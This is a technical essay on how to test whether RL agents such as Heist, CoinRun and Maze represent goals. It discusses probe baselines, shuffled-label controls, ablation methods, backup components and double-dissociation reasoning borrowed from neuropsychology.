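Input scaling is a more likely explanation. Adding the same constant to all 15 logits leaves the action probabilities unchanged, so the training objective does not determine the logits' average. The differences between logits carry the information, and they may be small compared with that average or with the value estimate, which has its own scale. Gradient descent with a fixed step size works poorly on such inputs, as does a probe with a penalty on large weights. Subtracting each input's mean and dividing by its standard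 deviation normally fixes this. Overfitting is very unlikely because the probe has only 64 weights and four offsets.

The activations may also have been recorded incorrectly. A probe on the value estimate alone would have only one number to work with, so near-chance scores would not be surprising. In the bilinear agent, the probe on the value estimate scored far lower than the probe on the logits. This explanation is a guess, and again the published summary neither confirms it nor rules it out.

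These two rows give more reason to doubt the low scores in the other five rows than the high ones. A failed fit can easily turn a high score into a low one, but it cannot produce 99.3 per cent on held-out frames. The high entity scores in the convolutional layers are therefore fairly reliable, but the low and middling direction scores are not. The two-stage account also depends on those direction scores, because it requires direction to be hard to read at conv2a (42.7 per cent) and conv4a (51.7 per cent). A poor fit could have lowered both of those scores.

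### Presence and pursuit

Even a perfectly fitted entity probe may be reading something other than the agent's choice. Because the order of the keys is fixed, the current target follows from which keys are still in the maze. Let b, g and r be 1 if the blue, green or red key is still there and 0 if it is not. Now score the four entities like this:

- blue key: 4b
- green key: 3g
- red key: 2r
- gem: 1

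The current target always has the highest score. If the blue key is present, it scores highest, with 4. If the blue key is gone and the green key is present, the green key scores highest, with 3, and so on down to the gem. These scores are linear in b, g and r, so an entity probe can reach 100 per cent accuracy on a layer that only detects which keys are present, even if that layer doesn't represent what the agent is pursuing.

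On levels with all three locks, a probe may be able to predict the next goal without using the maze. If the corner that displays the collected keys is empty, the blue key comes next, so a few dozen pixels might be enough.

According to the localisation claim, the convolutional layers identify the target and the dense layers receive the result. Identifying the target is different from listing the remaining keys, although such a list is a natural place for the agent to get its target from. If the convolutional layers only list what is on the screen, any step from that list to a target happens later, possibly in fc1, and there may be no separate step at all. The dense layers could go straight from "blue key here, green key there, wall between" to "left".

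Ordinary levels cannot be used to distinguish these possibilities, but other mazes could. The Heist study already has one that comes close, a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one entity in each arm. All four entities are visible at the start, so the inventory is the same every time, and the agent takes the blue key first in about 93 per cent of runs. A researcher could train a probe on ordinary levels and apply it in the cross maze before the agent commits to an arm. If the probe still outputs "blue" in the other 7 per cent of runs, it reads an inventory, whereas if it outputs the entity that the agent then collects, it reads something closer to a choice. Overall accuracy would not separate the two, since a probe that always outputs "blue" would score about 93 per cent. A thousand runs would yield only about 70 useful cases, some of them due to random sampling of the agent's actions, so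 it would be better to have the agent always take its most probable action.

A second design would seal the blue key inside a closed pocket of wall and remove the blue lock. The blue key would stay in view for the whole episode, but the agent could only make progress by going for the green one. A probe that only detects which keys are present would still output "blue". The agent might also go for the blue key and spend the episode at the wall, in which case the result would be informative about the agent but not about the probe. The cleanest remedy would also take the most work. It would require training a new agent on levels where the order of keys varies and the layout of the locks shows which comes first. The same visible keys would then correspond to different targets, so a probe could not identify the target from presence alone.

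In Maze, the corresponding question is whether a signal for the cheese also predicts that the agent will go to it. Mini and colleagues' agent sometimes headed for the corner even when the cheese was in plain view. A probe for pursuit would have to predict the agent's choice better than their three maze distances do. Oozeer and colleagues' probes don't address this question.

### Baselines from the input and from untrained networks

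An easy check is to train the same probe on the raw observation. If the probe is as accurate there as on the layer's activations, the layer has not made the property easier to decode.

An experiment on a Craftax agent shows how much this check can matter. Craftax is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which the player gathers materials, crafts tools and fights monsters. The agent, the same one whose goals an experimenter could only partly redirect, was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps with PPO. The experimenter trained linear probes to predict the next achievement that would earn a reward, the next item the agent would gather, the next item it would craft and the next square it would interact with. The probes were highly accurate, but so were the baseline probes on the observation, because what the player can see and is carrying often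 makes the next step obvious.

The experimenter concluded that the agent does not linearly represent these goals. The tie alone supports only a weaker conclusion, because an agent that copied a fact from its input and then relied on it would produce the same tie. But the experimenter also added the probes' weight vectors to the agent's activations, and this did not make it pursue other goals, although inserting a small share of the weights from retrained copies did. Together, these results leave little reason to think that the probes had found the agent's goals.

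The Heist table has no row for a probe on the raw image, so we cannot tell how much of the 99.3 per cent accuracy at conv3a a probe could have achieved from the pixels alone. Conv1a might have served as a rough substitute, but its probe did not work. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a summary of the work on the Sokoban agent, plots baseline probes on the observation beside the probes on the agent's internal state, so readers can compare the two at each layer.

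Another baseline is the same network without training. Random filters still respond differently to different colours and shapes, and they spread the image over many channels, which can make a property easier to read by accident. Alain and Bengio probed a small, untrained convolutional network on images of handwritten digits. Probe error on new images fell from 8 per cent at the input to 2 per cent after the random layers, with most of the improvement at the first step that sets negative values to zero. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) brought this baseline to video games, comparing trained encoders with an identical one that had random weights and with a classifier that always gives the most common answer. For Heist, an untrained copy of the five-convolution network would show how much of the jump at conv2a is due to learning. Keys have distinctive colours, so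 the untrained copy might do rather well.

If a linear probe scores low on a property but a small neural network scores much higher, the layer contains the information in a nonlinear form. In the Breakout and Pong networks of *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, nonlinear probes did only marginally better than linear ones, so the linear scores were a fair guide. The comparison would be harder to interpret for direction in Heist, because the information is present at every layer and a powerful enough probe on conv1a could learn to solve the maze itself.

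### Shuffled labels

Probes on wide layers can also memorise more. Hewitt and Liang devised a test for this in language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Probes are trained on a real task, such as predicting each word's part of speech, and on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only memorise them. The test's measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

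Selectivity can reveal differences that accuracy does not. Probes for parts of speech on two layers of the language model ELMo differed only marginally in accuracy but greatly in selectivity. On one of those layers, the probe was no more accurate than a baseline probe on random representations, yet much more selective. Linear probes were also more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is a decent argument for using linear probes.

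Later work found problems with this measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task rather trivial and unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran control tasks on a model with random weights and found that control accuracy dropped substantially. Accuracy should have stayed the same if it depended only on the probe. A high control score can therefore mean that the representation keeps individual words distinct, which is not a fault in the probe.

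For an agent that plays whole episodes, the shuffling has to keep each episode's labels in order. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies networks that track a hidden state through a sequence, and it swaps entire sequences of labels between examples. Its control probes scored within a quarter of a percentage point of what a probe could achieve from position in the sequence alone, while the real probes scored between 93.8 and 100 per cent. The same swap would work in Heist, but every three-lock episode goes through the targets in the same order, so labels from another episode would often be correct by coincidence. The control score would therefore show how accurate a probe can be just by telling early frames from late ones.

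*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a language model will succeed from a given internal state. Success rates depend on the state's position in the text, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still score higher than the controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

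The equivalent in Heist would be to shuffle the target labels only among frames with the same keys visible. On ordinary levels, all those frames have the same label, so shuffling changes nothing and the selectivity is zero. Even perfect accuracy on such data is therefore no evidence that a probe reads more than the inventory.

### Whether the network uses what the probe reads

None of these controls shows whether the agent uses the information a probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that this information may be left over from earlier processing. The direct test is to steer the agent along the direction the probe found and check whether its behavior changes.

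*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes such a test with two agents on a 9 × 7 grid. Each agent has to reach a goal at the end of one of three corridors, and they get a penalty if they collide. Agent A receives its own goal but never agent B's, so it has to infer B's corridor from B's movements. A linear probe on A's memory predicted B's corridor at chance level at the start (an F1 of 0.344) but reached an F1 of 0.903 by step five.

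The experimenter then scaled the probe's weight vector for a corridor to the size of A's memory state and added it to that state during a live episode. A's action probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but its longer-run behaviour did not change. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor had more effect than a random vector, and its effect was only 1.35 times as large.

The 0.903 result has other weaknesses. By step five, B may be visibly heading into a corridor, and without a baseline probe on the observation, it is unclear how much inference A's memory adds. The experimenter also acknowledges that the two agents share the same weights, so the apparent model of B may come from the computation A uses to choose its own corridor.

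The failed injection does not prove that A ignores B's intent, however. The experimenter's preferred explanation is that the direction that best predicts the corridor differs from the direction the policy reads. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how this can happen. They study probes that predict a number, fitted by least squares. Take the directions in which the activations vary independently of one another. The probe's weight on any one of them is

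w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is that direction's covariance with the target property, σ² is its variance, n is the number of samples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, λ is 0 and the probe divides by the variance alone. A direction that hardly varies, and that the network ignores, can then get an enormous weight from a tiny chance correlation. With 8,000 samples and a target whose standard deviation is 1, an irrelevant direction with a standard deviation of 1 typically gets a weight of about 0.01. If its standard deviation is 0.01, the weight is about 1.1.

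Emneby and colleagues tested probes on a small transformer that predicts a random process with three hidden states, where the correct output after any intervention is known exactly. The unpenalised probe's prediction error was about a fortieth of the penalised probe's, but its error was about 110 times larger when they used the probes to change the network's output. The unpenalised probe's directions were almost at right angles to the ones they found by optimising for the effect of interventions. In the language model Llama-2-7B, intervening along an unpenalised probe for a person's birth year gave an error of 13.7, the same as not intervening. A penalised probe reduced this to 7.1, close to the 6.4 from direct optimisation.

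More data does not always solve the problem, which remained in the small transformer even though its data covered every possible sequence up to length eight. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by how well interventions work, even if this lowers accuracy somewhat. The Heist probes are classifiers, so the formula does not apply exactly, but a table that ranks layers by accuracy alone can have the same problem.

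Probe accuracy can also fail to show which layers affect the output. In Chameleon-7B, a model that processes images and text, the probe in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) was 100% accurate at all 32 layers, but intervening on a single layer had the largest effect at layer 5. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image transformers that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could recover the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at those positions changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count.

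Those middle layers give reason for caution in interpreting Heist's dense layers, where entity accuracy falls to 76.8 per cent. The lower score does not show that the target has stopped mattering there, nor does the peak at conv3a show that it matters most there. One way to test whether the information matters is to delete it and see what the agent can no longer do. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts that Elazar and colleagues did this with language models in 2021 and found that a property's probe accuracy need not track its importance to the task. Later work added the requirements that the deletion remove all of the information about the property and leave unrelated information intact.

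## Removing channels and layers

The most direct way to find out whether an agent depends on part of its network is ablation, which means overwriting that part and seeing what the agent can no longer do. If later layers rely on a channel for the position of the next key, overwriting that channel should send the agent to the wrong place. The result depends a good deal on what the experimenter replaces the channel with and what they measure afterwards.

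### What to put in a channel's place

An ablated channel still passes a number to the next layer. Let h be the channel's activation at one position on one frame, with mean μ and standard deviation σ over ordinary play. There are four common choices for the number that replaces h.

- Zero ablation sets h to 0.
- Mean ablation sets h to μ.
- Resampling sets h to the value it had on another frame, picked at random.
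- Projection removes one direction, a particular mixture of channels, and leaves the rest of the layer alone.

Suppose a channel's activation h ranges from 20 to 55, with a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 8. Zero is more than four standard deviations below the mean and never occurs in play. Suppose also that a unit in the next layer computes max(0, 5.5 − 0.1h), which normally gives a value between 0 and 3.5. On a frame where h is 50, the unit outputs 0.5. Mean ablation raises this to 2.0, and a resampled value of 24 raises it to 3.1. Zero ablation raises it to 5.5, far above anything that later layers received in training. If the agent then walks into a wall, the cause may be the unusual input rather than the loss of whatever information the channel carried.

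The typical (root-mean-square) change to h is σ = 8 for mean ablation, √2 × σ = 11.3 for resampling and √(μ² + σ²) = 35.9 for zero ablation. So zeroing this channel changes h about four and a half times as much as setting it to the mean, although both remove the same information.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two kinds of harm deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the insertion of false or incoherent information. To keep spoofing to a minimum they search for the constant a that does the least damage on average,

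a* = argmin E[L(M(x, a), M(x))],

where M(x) is the network's normal output, M(x, a) its output with the component fixed at a, and L a measure of the difference. No constant depends on the current input, so all constants delete equally much, and any damage beyond that of a* is spoofing. Li and Janson tried this on GPT-2 small, a language model, with sentences that it had to complete with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1 per cent of the damage of zero ablation, 33.0 per cent of the damage of mean ablation and 17.7 per cent of the damage of resampling. Most of what the usual methods measured was spoofing.

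Some image transformers have "registers", extra slots that correspond to no part of the image. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, zeroed the registers of one such network, which cut its accuracy at classifying images from 62.0 to 25.4 per cent. When they replaced the registers with their mean, matched random noise or the registers from other images, accuracy stayed between 62.0 and 62.1 per cent. Accuracy therefore depended on having plausible numbers in the registers, but not on any particular content. Replacing the slot that summarises the whole image with its mean cut accuracy to 0.1 per cent, which shows that mean ablation can detect content where it matters.

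*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting channels to zero in convolutional image classifiers did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. One likely reason is that many channels output zero most of the time. A channel that outputs 0 at 95 per cent of positions and 40 at the rest has a mean of 2, a value it never outputs. A channel that detects buzzsaws may normally output zero where there is no buzzsaw.

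Zero can also be a meaningful activation value. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* reports that the average activation of one conv4a channel in the Heist agent rises from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 as the player collects items. Setting that channel to zero would therefore mimic a nearly finished level more than it would remove the channel's information.

Mean ablation and resampling delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs and keep whatever is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. If an experimenter took the mean of a Heist channel over frames where the blue key comes next, the ablated channel would still signal "blue key next", and the agent's behaviour might not change. The reference frames therefore have to cover every stage of the game.

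### Blinding the CoinRun agent to buzzsaws

The best evidence that a convolutional feature identifies an entity still comes from using projection on the five-convolution CoinRun agent.

They first had to find a direction for each kind of object. They took a few thousand frames and estimated how much each activation in conv2b contributed to the value estimate. If A is the layer's activations and F is the rest of the network up to the value estimate, the contributions are

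∫₀¹ ∇F(αA) dα ⊙ A,

which means raising the activations gradually from zero to A, tracking how sensitive the value estimate is to each one along the way, and multiplying the average sensitivity by the activation. The contributions add up to F(A) − F(0). A standard technique (non-negative matrix factorisation) then grouped the channels into a few mixtures that explained most of these contributions. One mixture responded to buzzsaws, another to coins and another to enemies moving left.

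Each mixture is a vector v with 32 numbers, one per channel. To blind the agent to it, the designers used the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/|v|²,

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a set of activations h by P subtracts the part of h that lies along v. With only two channels, v = (2, 1) and h = (7, 1), the part along v is 3v = (6, 3), which leaves (1, −2). That remainder is at right angles to v, so nothing that v could pick up is left in it. The designers built P into the weights of conv3a, the layer after conv2b, at every position of its 5 × 5 filters. The vectors turned out to lie almost entirely along single channels, so the edit was close to deleting conv3a's connections from one channel of conv2b.

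They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure.

| Share of levels failed (%) | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

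Removing the buzzsaw direction raised the number of levels lost to buzzsaws from 37 to 1,276 and left the other failures about where they were. The agent still finished 87 per cent of levels, so it could still run, jump and dodge enemies. Removing the other direction made the agent run into left-moving enemies and had no effect on its handling of buzzsaws. (Failures from right-moving enemies also rose, from 12 levels to 97, perhaps because enemies turn round.)

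General damage to the network is unlikely to explain this pattern. If the edits had only made conv3a's input abnormal, the agent should have become generally clumsier, and both edits should have had similar effects. The researchers also chose the directions by their effect on the value estimate, then tested whether editing them changed how the agent died. Editing a direction that mattered only to the critic would not have changed how the agent died.

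The bottom row shows how bad complete blindness would be. The agent could not see the buzzsaws at all and lost 32.20 per cent of levels to them. Relative to that, the edit achieved

(12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) = 12.39 / 31.83 ≈ 0.39,

or about 39 per cent of full blindness. The designers briefly tried repeating the procedure to remove more, but got no further than about 50 per cent without affecting the agent's other abilities.

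The network has no skip connections, so conv3a receives only the pooled output of conv2b, and the edit removes any effect of v on conv3a. Whatever the agent still used to avoid buzzsaws must therefore have come through the other 31 dimensions of conv2b. Consistent with this, when the designers grouped conv2b's activations into 16 mixtures, two responded to buzzsaws, and one of those also responded to platforms.

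The edits support the first half of the first stage in the two-stage account of Heist. They show that a convolutional layer identifies a kind of object and that the agent acts on that information. But the object is a buzzsaw, and recognising a hazard is not the same as choosing a target. A similar edit for the coin might do very little, because an agent trained on levels with the coin at the far right can succeed by running right. The edits also leave the dense layers unchanged, so they cannot show that those layers play no part in identifying objects. Unfortunately, the Heist probes skip conv2b, the only layer of this design where its makers found object detectors easy to pick out.

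### A maze agent without its last convolution

Skip connections let an experimenter remove a whole layer and still have a working agent. A residual block without its convolution passes on its input unchanged, so the next layer receives its usual activations minus the convolution's contribution.

Oozeer and colleagues removed the filters in the last convolution of their bilinear Maze agent and tested it on 20 mazes, with at most 200 steps in each. The agent could still solve mazes but took more steps on average. Restoring just the two most important filters for each of the layer's output channels brought performance back completely. Two filters per channel were also enough when they reduced all the convolutions at once. With one filter per channel, the agent reached the cheese after some wrong turns, and with none it hit the 200-step limit.

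The experiment shows that the last convolution isn't necessary for solving mazes, but it may still contribute a lot when it is present. With or without it, the skip connection carries the block's input to the dense layer, and the cheese's location was already readable from that input. The extra steps the agent takes without the convolution don't show what the convolution contributes. The agent could take longer because its information about the cheese's location is less precise, or because it keeps taking wrong turnings even though that information is exact.

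The test was also small, so even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent. The complete failure with no filters is hard to interpret because the ablation may have included the convolutions on the main path. These have no connection around them, so ablating them would mean the output no longer depended on the image.

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested this tolerance in image classifiers by resetting single residual blocks to the random weights they had before training. In a 152-layer network, this raised the average error rate on small photographs only from 8.54 to 8.74 per cent. But the network did badly when they reset all the apparently unimportant layers together, so each block was dispensable only as long as most of the others kept their trained weights.

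*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) compares removing blocks one at a time with removing them together, in a classifier with six attention blocks and six Mamba blocks. Removing one attention block lowered accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on average. Removing all six lowered it by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the separate losses. For the Mamba blocks, the joint loss was 3.67 times the sum.

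Kousar and Zia also ran a control that would be worth copying in game agents. Mean ablation adds a perturbation Δ to the network. They shuffled the channels of Δ, which keeps its size and its point of entry but destroys its relation to what the block computed. For single blocks, the shuffled perturbation did almost exactly as much damage as the real one, with an average difference of 0.016 points over the twelve blocks, against a typical loss of 0.34. Most of the damage from removing one block therefore reflected how fragile the network was at that point. When they perturbed all six attention blocks together, though, real ablation caused a loss of 20.6 points and the most closely matched shuffle only 7.8. This shows that what the blocks computed did matter, although removing them one at a time had hidden the effect.

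The five-convolution network has no side branches, but the second route for buzzsaws suggests that channels within a layer can be redundant in the same way. The amount of redundancy varies in other agents. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained agents to move a robot arm to a target and zeroed their convolutional channels one by one. Removing any single channel barely affected agents for one arm, the Fetch, but agents for another, the Jaco, depended heavily on a few channels in the first layer. Removing one filter that looked almost dead when visualised reduced success from 81 to 72 per cent. Some ablations improved agents that were performing below their best, and *How Do You Act?* (2020) also reported improvements in simpler control tasks.

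### Backups and counterweights

Later layers can also make up for damage to earlier ones. Most of the evidence comes from language models, where this is called self-repair, or the Hydra effect after *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When researchers remove a component that pushes the model towards the right answer, later components change what they contribute, and the answer worsens less than expected.

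Removing components one at a time can miss backup components as well as the original ones. GPT-2 small has eight documented backups for the attention heads that supply a name in a sentence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the model's heads by the damage from removing each one alone, and the eight backups came near the bottom. This ranking scored 0.60 at separating them from other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised the score to 0.94. An experimenter who ablates the parts of an agent one at a time could miss a backup for goal identification in the same way.

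It is tempting to picture a network noticing the damage and responding to it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, have a less dramatic explanation. They studied how models judge statements true or false, and varied the signal in one important component by degrees. Call its strength λ, with λ = 1 for the normal signal, 0 for none and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. The contribution of a later unit to the right answer then followed a straight line:

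E(λ) = own + γλ.

Suppose "own" is 1 and γ is −3. The unit normally contributes −2, which works against the right answer, but it contributes +1 when the signal is removed. It follows the same rule in both cases, even though it appears to compensate for the ablation. Such a unit is a counterweight because it offsets the signal when the signal is present. Of 81 later directions tested in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91.

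All of this evidence comes from one kind of question with a one-word answer, and the effect would need to be tested separately in a game-playing agent. But a counterweight requires only a later unit with the right weights, which any deep network could have. Ahmad and colleagues also note that zero, mean and resample ablation correspond to different values of λ for different inputs, and that the experimenter doesn't choose these values. Two ablations of the same channel in Heist could therefore remove different amounts of a target signal, or even reverse it.

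### Early damage and late damage

A layer's depth alone affects how much removing part of it harms the agent. So if the Heist agent failed more often after losing a few channels of conv2a than after losing a few units of fc2, that would not show that conv2a is where the agent finds its goal.

Damage to an early layer changes the input of every layer after it. If conv2a no longer detects walls or keys properly, fc1 and fc2 get unusable input even if they are intact. When the damage is near the output, the network may still identify which key comes next, but the agent can't act on that information because every move it makes goes through fc2. In both cases the agent wanders about the maze and gets no reward, since Heist gives one only at the gem.

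Image classifiers have no goals, yet some show a similar imbalance between early and later layers. Zhang and colleagues trained a plain fully connected network to recognise handwritten digits, then reset one layer at a time to its weights from before training. Resetting the first layer destroyed performance, while resetting later layers had little effect. Plain convolutional classifiers behaved similarly, but in residual networks the sensitive layers were spread throughout. Sensitivity in an agent's early layers therefore doesn't, on its own, show that those layers identify the goal.

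The type of damage matters as well. When Zhang and colleagues gave any one layer of the digit network new random weights instead of its own initial ones, accuracy fell to chance. The network still needed its later layers, because training had fitted the rest of the network to their initial weights. Dai and colleagues found something similar in their robot agents, which still worked when they reset later layers to their weights from early in training. The Fetch agents worked even when they reset the output layer to its initial weights. That layer chooses the robot's movements, and the agent can't act without it, yet it seems to have learned hardly anything that the agent needed. Showing that a layer is necessary for action therefore doesn't show that the agent learned to act there.

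The Heist study could use its 60 snapshots to run a version of this experiment, resetting single layers to earlier points in training. The results would show which layers still had to change at each stage, but not what the layers do, unless the experimenter measured more than reward.

### Separate scores for target and movement

Measuring two things separately can do a lot to fix this. One score should track which goal the agent pursues, and another how well it reaches that goal, whether or not it is the right one.

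The lock-free cross maze from the Heist study suits this well. The target score could be the share of runs in which the agent takes the blue key first, counting only runs in which it takes something (around 93 per cent for the undamaged agent). The share of runs in which it takes nothing should be reported separately, as in the Heist study's steering experiments, because an agent that rarely reaches anything could still have a perfect target score.

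For the movement score, let d be the length of the shortest path from the player to the entity it eventually collects. The score is the share of moves that are legal (the player doesn't walk into a wall) and reduce d. An agent that goes directly to the wrong key therefore scores well. This definition slightly inflates scores, because an agent that reaches any entity must have made some progress towards it. Runs in which the player collects nothing need a separate rule, such as using the entity that gives the highest score. Scoring a player that moves at random in the same way would show how high a score to expect by chance.

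If damage to some conv3a channels cut the target score from 93 to 30 per cent and left the movement score unchanged, that would be good evidence that the channels help to set the target. But damage to fc1 might bias the agent towards moving right. The agent would then walk competently down the right-hand arm and collect whatever was there, which on a fixed layout looks just like a change of target. Shuffling the entities between the arms distinguishes the two cases, because only an agent with a new target would follow it from arm to arm.

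Small errors can also compound over an episode, since one wrong turn puts the player somewhere the undamaged agent would never have been. To keep these errors from accumulating, an experimenter can record frames from the undamaged agent, feed them to the damaged network and compare the two networks' action probabilities frame by frame. This measures the immediate effect on the next move but does not measure whether the agent would have recovered from its mistake, so it is best used alongside complete runs.

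### Choosing and testing on the same levels

An experimenter who uses the same levels to pick a channel and to measure its effect will tend to overestimate that effect. Suppose a layer has 32 channels and the agent fails 10 per cent of levels whether or not one is removed. With 100 levels per channel, each measured failure rate has a standard error of 3 points, so the highest of the 32 will typically be about 6 points too high by chance. If the experimenter reported only that channel, removing it would appear to raise the failure rate from 10 to 16 per cent, but the effect would disappear on a new set of levels.

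The error can also cause a study to miss a real feature. One of the designers of the CoinRun network raised this concern about an early study of why CoinRun agents run past the coin. The study used the altered test levels both to select the directions in the network that contributed most to the value estimate and to measure their contributions. A coin direction could have kept some influence on the value estimate in those levels but too little to be selected, so the network would have seemed to have no coin feature. The designer suggested selecting the directions on ordinary levels and then measuring the same directions on the altered levels.

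If a coin direction did contribute less there, the comment went on, there would be two possible reasons. The lower part of the network might respond less to the coin, or the upper part might give that response less weight in the value estimate. The designer suspected a mixture of both. For anyone trying to locate a goal, the difference is important: in the first case the agent no longer detects the coin as well, and in the second it detects the coin but attaches less value to it. Comparing the activations themselves on the two sets of levels would help to tell them apart. (The altered levels were also stranger than the study had intended. They lacked the velocity squares that this network had always seen in the corner of the screen.)

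The Heist study discarded channels step by step, narrowing 32 down to 13 that were enough to keep the agent out of a chosen region in 100 per cent of trials. This result calls for the same precaution, because the procedure continued only while the success rate held up, and some of the perfect score could be luck with the particular mazes. Testing the final 13 on new mazes, with several random sets of 13 channels for comparison, would show how much of the score was luck.

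## Whether damage at two depths separates two functions

If damage to a few conv3a channels lowered the Heist agent's target score but not its movement score, that would be half of the evidence for a division between finding the goal and acting on it. Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain injuries, have debated since the 1950s what the other half would add.

### Why one dissociation is not enough

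A dissociation is a case in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), traces the debate to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who considered damage to the brain's temporal lobes that impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. The temporal lobes might serve both senses, with sight the easier of the two to disrupt, so the damage doesn't show that they serve only sight. Similarly, a patient who can read common words but not rare ones probably struggles because rare words are harder, not because a separate system reads them.

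The same could be true in Heist. To choose a target, the agent has to work out which keys are left, but it may need only a rough idea of where the walls are to walk down a corridor. Blurring features almost anywhere in the network could then lower the target score first, even if the same channels served both functions.

Teuber's remedy was to look for damage elsewhere with the opposite effect. Together the two cases make a double dissociation. The invented numbers below show what this would look like in Heist, for an agent that scores 93 per cent on target and 95 per cent on movement before any damage.

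| Invented scores (%) | Reaches the right entity | Moves competently |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to convolutional layers | 35 | 90 |
| Damage to dense layers | 88 | 55 |

The argument runs as follows:

1. Convolutional damage lowers the target score, so choosing a target depends on something in those layers.
2. The same damage barely affects movement. Either movement does not depend on that something, or movement is just harder to disrupt.
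3. Dense damage lowers the movement score a lot, so movement is not harder to disrupt in general.
4. Dense damage barely affects the target score, so choosing a target depends little on whatever the dense layers lost.

If all this holds, each function relies on something that the other needs much less.

Neuropsychologists who argue this way usually also assume that damage only removes parts of the system and adds none, and that the patients' minds had the same structure before their injuries. The second assumption is a large one for people, but it is safe for neural networks because an experimenter can damage two copies of the same agent.

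One shared resource cannot explain the results if each site of damage harms a different ability more than the other site does, a condition Davies credits to the psychologist Tim Shallice. Suppose both functions did draw on one resource. As damage used it up, the target score would decline steadily, while the movement score would hold until the damage was severe and then collapse. Mild damage might give a target score of 70 and a movement score of 90, and severe damage 40 and 15. One resource can explain this apparent double dissociation, in which the mildly damaged agent is better at moving than at choosing targets and the severely damaged agent is the reverse, because severe damage lowered both scores further. The invented table meets Shallice's condition, since 35 is below 88 and 55 is below 90.

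Two patients with memory problems show how useful the argument can be. In the 1960s most psychologists thought that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. The patient HM fitted this model. After brain surgery he could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory, as if the damage lay beyond the short-term stage. A later patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits after a head injury but learned new material normally. Shallice at first thought this was theoretically impossible. KF's case shifted support towards models with a second route into long-term memory.

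In Heist, only partial damage to the later layers can produce the result in the bottom row of the table, because an agent that cannot move at all reaches no entity, right or wrong.

### Swinging a pole and steering a cart

*How Do You Act?* reports a pattern that looks like a double dissociation between two layers. The experimenters trained agents on three control tasks with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions such as how hard to push. In cart-pole swing-up, the agent moves a cart along a rail to swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there. Pendulum swing-up has no cart, and in cart-pole balance the agent only has to keep the pole up. Each policy had two hidden layers, with 400 and 300 units.

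*How Do You Act?* set a block of neighbouring units to zero for a whole episode, then moved the block along by ten units and ran another episode. The blocks ranged from 5 to 90 per cent of a layer. A block of 120 units, 30 per cent of the first layer, gave 29 ablations. The study compared the damaged agent's total reward with the undamaged agent's.

| Task | Swing-up | Cart | First-layer damage | Second-layer damage |
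|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | yes | yes | steady decline | sharp decline, even with small blocks |
| Pendulum swing-up | yes | no | steady decline | little effect up to a third of units |
| Cart-pole balance | no | yes | generally no effect up to half of units | sharp decline, even with small blocks |

Damaging the first layer worsens performance on the two tasks that involve a swing-up, while damaging the second worsens performance on the two that involve a cart. The experimenters infer that the first layer represents how to swing the pole up and the second represents how to control the cart.

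But each task has its own network. Neuropsychologists can combine the cases of HM and KF because they assume that both men's memories once worked the same way. The pendulum agent and the balancing agent learned different tasks from scratch, so there is no reason to expect units at the same depth to have the same function. Within any one network, the result shows only that one layer tolerates more damage than the other. A policy with 700 hidden units probably has far more than it needs to balance a pole, and training may have left the spare units in different layers for different tasks. The experimenters suggest unused capacity as one reason why some ablations did no harm.

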